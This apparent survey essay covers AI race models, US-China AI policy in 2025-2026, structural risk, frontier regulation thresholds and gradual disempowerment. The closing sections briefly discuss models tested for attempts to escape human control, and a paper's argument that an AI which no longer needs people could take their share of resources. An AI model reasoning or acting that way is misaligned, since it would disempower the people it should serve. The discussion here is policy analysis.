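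The cancellation makes sense if holding back doesn't change the probability of disaster. If China would build AGI anyway, and no more safely, American restraint makes nobody safer. But if restraint would lead China to slow down, or would leave more time for safety work, it changes the probability of disaster, so the disaster no longer cancels out. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how rivals would react, which can't be settled with algebra.

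### How much is it worth to win?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium. The winner's advantage, *W*, ranges from 0 to 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W* corresponds to enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Racing lowers a country's safety level from 1 to 0.85. If that means a 15 per cent chance of disaster, even a country that is certain to win by racing can expect only 0.85. If it and an equally capable rival both pause, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 1 − *W*/2, where *W* is the loss from coming second. Racing against a rival that pauses can therefore be worthwhile only if *W* is above 0.3. So self-interest might be enough to support a moratorium, but only for countries that would not lose much by coming second.

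*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until it can dominate everybody else. Without international coordination, the race between superpowers then ends with one dominant winner, a loss of control that kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or a war that a laggard starts while it still can. The post presents reasoned scenarios without equations. Its predictions are less definite for the case where progress stalls before AI can automate AI research.

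RAND describes the disagreement behind these assumptions. One view is that rivals may be able to invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappears, as they have with other technologies. The other is that the leader may be able to entrench itself for good. RAND notes that the debate often relies on competing intuitions. A low value of *W* fits the first view and a high value fits the second, so whether a model makes a moratorium look easy or hopeless can depend on which view its designer finds more plausible.

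### Could two firms slow down by themselves?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to develop capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examined whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

In this model, two firms can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead of safety. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

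Suppose two equally advanced firms would each increase their profits by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they move only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. Both firms prefer this slower pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year.

But each firm could earn even more by pulling ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh found that this temptation makes lasting restraint impossible when the risk is low, and that racing can't last when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, much as in a trust dilemma, and the firms may race because each expects the other to.

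This supports part of what Stafford and colleagues found. If engineers make a disaster less likely without changing the pace of safety research, firms may start racing again. Faster safety research discourages racing because firms don't have to wait as long for it. But with one common form of risk, racing remains possible however close the pace of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with the simplest reading of *Racing to the Precipice*, which is that secrecy makes a race safer. They assume that a firm can hide a new system until it deploys it. The longer a firm can hide the system, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to hold back. In a race with a single choice, a team can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a continuing race, it can also speed up when it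 sees a rival do so, and the threat of this may keep both slow.

### Have the models faced any data?

Han and colleagues used a model because there wasn't enough data on AI races, and nobody appears to have tested any of these models statistically since. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, comes closer to using real numbers. It calibrates a model of rapid AI progress and applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. It estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from disregard for the harm a firm's risks do to others, and from the contest for the prize. These estimates depend on the model being right, and calibration doesn't test whether firms behave as the model assumes.

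Emery-Xu and colleagues compared their model with history instead. The model predicts that a state publicly known to be slightly behind will take risks, and they point to the American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa was also fairly advanced when it built nuclear weapons, but it hid them and didn't set off a race. The four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, only illustrate the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues could choose cases that fit and nobody can measure the enmity or decisiveness of a past race precisely enough to rule out other explanations.

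Their example of a large gap with private information is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In the model, a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks, and the United States did build missiles quickly. But by 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, and it still kept building, reaching more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken belief about being behind can't explain that later buildup.

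## How did rivalry between the United States and China change the race question?

In 2018, researchers who studied AI races mostly wanted to know how to avoid one. That January, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the company GoodAI launched a public competition called "Race Avoidance" for ideas on making a race less dangerous. By 2025, most officials in Washington were trying to work out how to win, and the American government opened its AI Action Plan that year by announcing that the country was in a race for "global dominance".

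### Dafoe's conditions for cooperation

Dafoe called it imperative to look for ways to avoid or end a race. His agenda includes six conjectures about when countries are likely to cooperate on transformative AI.

| Cooperation is more likely if | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement | Could be favourable, if both come to see an unrestricted race as a threat to humanity's existence |
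| They already trust each other | Fairly favourable, since China and the West got on better than most rivals in an arms race |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| Compliance is quick and easy to check in public | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| A country that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats | Unfavourable, though new technology might help |
| Neither side has much else to gain by cheating | Unfavourable |

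How much a country loses when its rival cheats depends partly on "breakout time", which is how long the rival needs to turn a secret project into a usable advantage. If that takes years, the country can probably find out and respond.

Dafoe thought an international agency to set safety standards was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because countries can't accuse each other of cheating until they agree on what the rules require. A stronger agency could also inspect members and authorise sanctions.

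He also sketched an argument for staying ahead in his agenda. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he wrote, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. He asked whether the premise was robust, and his later paper with Stafford and Trager found that a close race is sometimes safer. But a government that accepts the premise can see holding back its rival as a safety measure.

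### The warning about race rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race, like a race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The paper acknowledged that such talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. It proposed that researchers find other ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI, so that people would see more reason to collaborate.

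Dafoe used Sputnik as an example of a public pushing its government into a race. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade people that the satellite didn't matter much. Within months, American technology policy had changed anyway, and Congress had created the research agency now called DARPA. With AI, companies and officials raised much more of the alarm themselves.

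### How Washington decided to win

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China began with this plan, and technology companies used those fears. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

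The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the fear official backing in 2021. In its final report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Four years later, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued against an American race to superintelligence.

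In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Transformer, the administration was partly worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

People from long-term AI governance helped bring this about. Transformer cites a Wired report that traces much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, where Flynn later worked, and at the White House's science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at FHI. Flynn had advised people to go into government, and some who did helped slow China down.

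In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Critics replied that the commission had offered no substantive evidence that China was racing to AGI, and compared its report to the missile gap warnings of the 1950s.

President Trump still described AI as a race in 2025 but changed what winning meant. His Action Plan aimed to spread American technology as widely as possible, remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and discourage states from regulating AI. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

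The same slogan could therefore support opposite policies on chips. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, every advanced chip sold to China is a risk. But if winning means getting other countries to depend on American products, selling chips to China may help the United States win, as Sacks argued.

### The case for competing

The strongest argument for competing is that the winner might keep its advantage and use it badly. Dario Amodei wrote that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a militarily superior alliance.

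Export controls also have a practical advantage over a treaty. The United States can impose them without China's consent or trust, so Dafoe's obstacles to cooperation mostly don't apply. If the controls work, they may give the leader more time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. American officials had some reason to think the American lead was small, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had reproduced key parts of a new OpenAI model within about two months of its release.

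The entente is harder to defend as a way to reduce the danger of a race. China's leaders would probably see it as a demand to give up power, backed by the threat of force. They would then have even more to lose by coming second, which tends to make a race more dangerous.

### Was China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about race rhetoric in 2018. In 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China didn't appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The government wanted companies to adopt AI throughout the economy, partly to make China less dependent on low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

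Transformer adds that China's main plan for adopting AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't moved to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step that an American-style state project to build AGI would need. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion from all its investors. Transformer's article draws largely on a forthcoming paper that its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view.

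There is fairly good evidence that Beijing had not launched a crash programme. It is less informative about Chinese companies, several of whose leaders, including DeepSeek's, have said they want to build AGI. China's low spending may also partly result from the American controls. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Supporters of the controls could therefore cite the same facts as evidence that they work.

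Intentions can also change. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but it puts AGI in a national plan.

Still, the question matters a great deal if the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, because the United States might start racing in the mistaken belief that China already had. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it come true.

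There is a little evidence of the damage he and Cave had predicted. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In the United States, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These cases show people using the race as an argument against regulation, but they don't show that either country would have regulated more without it.

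### Calls to slow down in 2026

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, Wang published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The two views are compatible, but his emphasis had changed.

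Earlier, in July, employees of leading labs had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

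Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, and smaller research projects continued.

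Amodei thinks voluntary restraint isn't enough and wants Congress to make it compulsory. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do in banks.

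Amodei also wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. At first, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

OpenAI replied within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman for a flexible ceiling on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could manage the risks at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested tracking a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes them hard to compare. Competitors would need to settle this before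 agreeing on a ceiling, so that they know what compliance means.

OpenAI also warned that without common rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. But companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that applied to all the companies would avoid this problem.

### Can anyone check a pause?

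*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post by a blogger who has followed the industry's warnings since 2019, raises the problem of verification. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because it had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. It did so in a document that exposes it to legal penalties for false statements. But a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would need better evidence. Evaluators inside the company could provide some of it, if the rival trusted them.

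American law would also leave Chinese labs free to keep going. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and a new rule adds three months to each generation of models. If the two labs otherwise move at the same speed, the American lab will lose its whole lead in two generations. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

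Export controls could make it easier for American labs to wait, since a rival without enough chips can't catch up as quickly. Amodei has long supported tighter controls, so he can call for restraint without giving up on staying ahead. But China's leaders could reasonably conclude that he wants the United States to slow down only as far as its lead allows.

Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to keep that lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

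### The US–China dialogue

Trump was nonetheless willing to talk to China. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides were due to hold the talks by November.

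*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same thing. The White House's wording therefore doesn't show that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

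Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plan on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This resembles the agreement on standards that Dafoe recommended as a first step, but without an international agency to set them. A warning channel is also relatively easy to agree on, because neither side has to inspect the other's computers or give up any capability.

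The United States meanwhile kept tightening its chip controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule, announced on 16 November, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies. China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

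After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement.

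Human control over military decisions would be hard to verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions people must make. An inspector might find an officer's signature on every order without knowing whether the officer had made the decision.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Neither the United States nor China has tried anything so ambitious. By early December they had not agreed to limit training or slow development, and neither appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue. According to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness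 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Did the race models play a part?

There appears to be no documented link between the formal race models and either the 2026 pacing proposals or the US–China dialogue. OpenAI's fear that careful companies will lose to reckless ones resembles the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, but anyone in a competitive industry could have reached it without a formal model.

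Dafoe cites *Racing to the Precipice* in his agenda and singles out Amodei, among others, in the acknowledgements for comments, conversations and related work. Amodei may well have known the argument in 2018, but that doesn't show that he used it eight years later. More recently, politics seems to have influenced research instead, since Fudenberg and Koh's paper and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* both took up questions that had already come up in politics.

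## What is structural risk, and can rules aimed at single models address it?

Two governments that both want to avoid a disaster can still cause one because each fears what the other will do. In a structural risk like this one, the danger comes from incentives rather than from a particular accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who study AI risk tend to look only at the last step before a harm, asking who misused a system or why it malfunctioned, when the causes often go back much further.

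One of their examples is the European railway network before the First World War. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed account, this helped start and widen the war, although the trains ran as they should and nobody misused them.

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if the danger would have been about the same even if one person or machine had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

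Dafoe had already sketched the idea in his 2018 agenda, calling it "AI systemic risks". He meant bad outcomes, some very traditional, that can emerge when many agents compete and cooperate, and that new forms of AI can make worse. He thought the field had relatively neglected these risks.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

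Structural causes overlap with accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, acknowledges that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

### One warning system, three kinds of risk

Suppose a nuclear-armed state uses AI to search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack.

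The system might mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, as a Soviet warning system did in 1983. That would be an accident, and the state could make it less likely by testing the system better and having an officer check every alarm against other sensors.

It would be misuse if an intruder fed the system false data, or if a commander who wanted a war used it to invent an attack. Better security and tighter control over access would help.

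The structural risk remains even if the system makes no mistakes and everyone uses it as intended. As Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, the same kind of analysis might reveal the submarines the other side relies on to retaliate. The other side might then plan to launch at the first sign of trouble, and the first state would have to allow for that and give itself less time to decide. This would make war by misunderstanding more likely, even if neither side wants it and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Better engineering could make this worse, because a more accurate system is more frightening to the other side. The two states would probably need an agreement about what each may do.

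### How rules choose which models to cover

Rules for frontier models usually select them by their capabilities or by the amount of computation used to train them. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what regulators care about more directly, but developers can run them only once a model exists. Training computation is a cruder measure, but developers can estimate it before training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six, to get the number of arithmetic operations. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

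Computation has other advantages for regulators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger training runs need scarce chips and energy, so governments can see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict how capable their next models will be. This works less well once developers can improve a model in other ways, such as by letting it reason longer before it answers.

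Developers can also dispute which computation counts. A company might train a large model, use its output to teach a small one, and report only the computation for the small one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting such "teacher" models and discarded versions so that companies can't hide much of their work from oversight.

Even a perfect count covers only one model at a time, but some harms come from many models together. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in value from the American stock market. Dafoe's agenda lists the crash among accidents in complex systems, but the crash also fits his description of systemic risk.

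A hundred AI systems, each run by a different firm, could all sell shares when prices fall. Each sale might be prudent, but together they could cause a crash. If every firm had trained its own model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a rule that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> would cover none of the models, although their combined training would be 90 times the threshold. With a lower threshold, the regulator could test all hundred models for help with weapons or attempts to escape human control, but they could all pass and still cause a crash together.

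Rules for individual products can still reduce some structural risks, because they change incentives when they apply to every competitor. If the law had required every self-driving car to keep its emergency brake on, Uber's engineers would have had no competitive reason to turn theirs off. A safety standard for all frontier developers could reduce the pressure to race in the same way. This works when the regulator can identify a dangerous shortcut and forbid it, but the trading firms example involves no such shortcut.

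### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the models.

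Dafoe called a risk systemic when it arose from the way many agents interact. The EU's AI Act uses the term for risks whose consequences spread widely, so a single model can pose a systemic risk by itself. If a model taught thousands of people to make nerve gas, the danger would be systemic under the Act, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it misuse. The hundred trading systems together pose a systemic risk in Dafoe's sense, but the Act might not classify any one of them that way.

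The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold, partly based on how many businesses and people use them. The number of users is relevant to structural risk because a society that relies heavily on one model is more exposed to its faults. But the resulting duties, such as testing a model and reporting serious incidents, apply to each developer separately.

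### Why Google DeepMind set structural risk aside

By 2025 Dafoe was at Google DeepMind, where he and 29 others wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. The paper divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its definition of structural risk is close to the one from 2019. It covers harm from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or making one system safer.

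Shah and colleagues then leave structural risks out of the paper's scope. They explain that the category is much bigger than the others, each risk often needs its own solution, and a developer is badly placed to create the new norms or institutions required. They also leave out mistakes, but because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones much less likely than misuse or misalignment, whereas they offer no similar reassurance about structural risks.

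This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, and Shah and colleagues note that their work could still help. If engineers can train a model to pursue almost any target, for example, regulators can require models to follow rules that are too vague for ordinary software. The limit becomes a problem if every developer adopts it and nobody else takes responsibility for what it excludes.

### Is structural risk a job for AI regulators?

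One defence of this division of labour is that structural risk is too diffuse for a single law and that other fields already deal with parts of it. Diplomats negotiate over nuclear weapons, competition authorities deal with monopolies, and finance ministries can tax AI profits to support people who lose their jobs. An AI regulator responsible for all of this would need authority over arms control, competition and tax policy.

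*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers some support for this view. It describes a gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Much of the response would therefore have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can meet their needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, suggests redistribution, which could focus on displaced workers. It says the remedies for some other kinds of lost power will probably be political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

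The defence is correct that an AI safety agency shouldn't set unemployment benefits. But diplomats can't judge whether submarines are still safe from detection without help from people who know what AI can find in sensor data. For this reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to work with engineers. They also wanted work on shared norms to start before the norms became urgent. The defence also depends on voters and officials keeping the power to respond, which AI might weaken.

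### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed account of how people could lose that power. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more.

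AI could gradually make people less necessary. A firm that keeps humans making decisions may lose business to one that lets a faster AI decide, and a government that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, and each AI system may do just what its owner asks.

States that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. AI could put other states in the same position. Ramzanali worried that AI would shrink the tax base by replacing paid work. Kulveit and colleagues point out a danger in making up the lost revenue by taxing AI, because a state that lives on those taxes no longer needs its citizens to be productive. Payments from the state could replace lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that has less need of them.

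Problems in one part of society can also spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for weaker rules and make AI more popular, which helps it replace more workers. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs while the economy still appears to be thriving.

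The proposed remedies include measuring AI's share of GDP, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies and countries, the more reason they have to evade it. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. A shorter version of the paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

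### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The main objection is that somebody will still own the AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if AI systems do all the work but can't own property, all income goes to capital owners. These owners could have AI invest for them, and their spending would still shape culture. Leaders such as Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. The post's rough guess is that everybody losing power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

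Owning something valuable today doesn't guarantee influence later. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. If a family's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, its share of the total falls by more than 90 per cent in 20 years. An owner with a good AI adviser could avoid this by investing in growing businesses, but people with nothing to invest couldn't.

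The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most people would. The post largely accepts the second claim and adds that power could become concentrated this way without anyone plotting to seize it. Such a concentration of power would still be a structural risk.

A newer paper, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), argues formally that cooperation ends once AI neither needs people nor cares about them, so its argument also depends on what AI systems want. Legal rights protect people only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is greater than the share of resources they need. If people need 5 per cent of all resources, and the AI would lose 3 per cent without them and another 4 per cent in a conflict, it has reason to leave them alone, because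 it would lose 7 per cent to gain 5. Once it no longer needs them, it would lose only 4 per cent, so that reason is gone. An AI that cared about people wouldn't want to take their share, so the argument doesn't show that aligned AI would disempower anyone.

A different criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, so fear of AI could lead to mass opposition long before AI replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't. Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict. He thinks the conflict itself might cause the greatest disruption,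 and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the transition safe.

A little research also examines how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It treats people as empowered when they see reality accurately, know what matters to them and act on it. An AI system could undermine this kind of empowerment in one person's life, but such conversations can't show whether people as a group are losing influence over companies or governments.

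### Testing groups of AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, looks at a narrower problem that engineers can study now. The foundation is a research funder that grew out of GovAI's work on cooperation. The report describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. Two self-driving cars may share the goal of avoiding a crash but follow different conventions about who gives way, which is *miscoordination*. Systems that work for rivals may get into a *conflict* that leaves both sides worse off. Pricing systems may keep prices high through *collusion*, at customers' expense.

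The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including selection pressures, network effects and the difficulty of making credible commitments. Developers could test for some of these failures before release by running many systems together. Such tests would make part of structural risk much easier to regulate, although a laboratory test can't reproduce the incentives of a whole economy or of two nuclear powers.

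### From models to companies

Some lawyers and policy researchers now argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) do in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A regulator could then look at everything a company does, including how it uses unreleased models and how it rewards its staff. The Uber crash supports this approach, because a test of the car's vision system would have missed the main problem, but an inspector who talked to the engineers might have found it.

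California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 (2026) are part of a move towards rules for whole companies. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment does not happen in a single incident, so the law would not cover it, however large the developer.

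In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states with laws on safety frameworks. But ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Competition is a plausible reason that they did so.

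Company-level rules would prevent a developer from avoiding oversight by splitting its work among many small models. They would do less about the hundred trading firms, which could each have an excellent safety framework and still all sell at once. American stock exchanges deal with this problem by halting all trading when the market falls too far in a day, without first having to identify whose algorithm was responsible.

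## Why did the agenda narrow between 2021 and 2023?

ChatGPT can explain only part of the change. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed part of his agenda in 2018, and GovAI was already turning to practical policy by 2021. The older questions most likely stayed a small part of the field because they were hard and produced few results. Officials then began asking for advice on what to do in the next few years, and ChatGPT greatly increased demand for that advice. Job changes probably explain much of why the windfall clause was set aside. Money, reputation and company secrecy seem to have mattered less, though the evidence on all of them is thin.

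These explanations lead to different predictions about when the agenda should have narrowed and which older themes should have lasted. The predictions below are inferred from the explanations, not claims their supporters have made.

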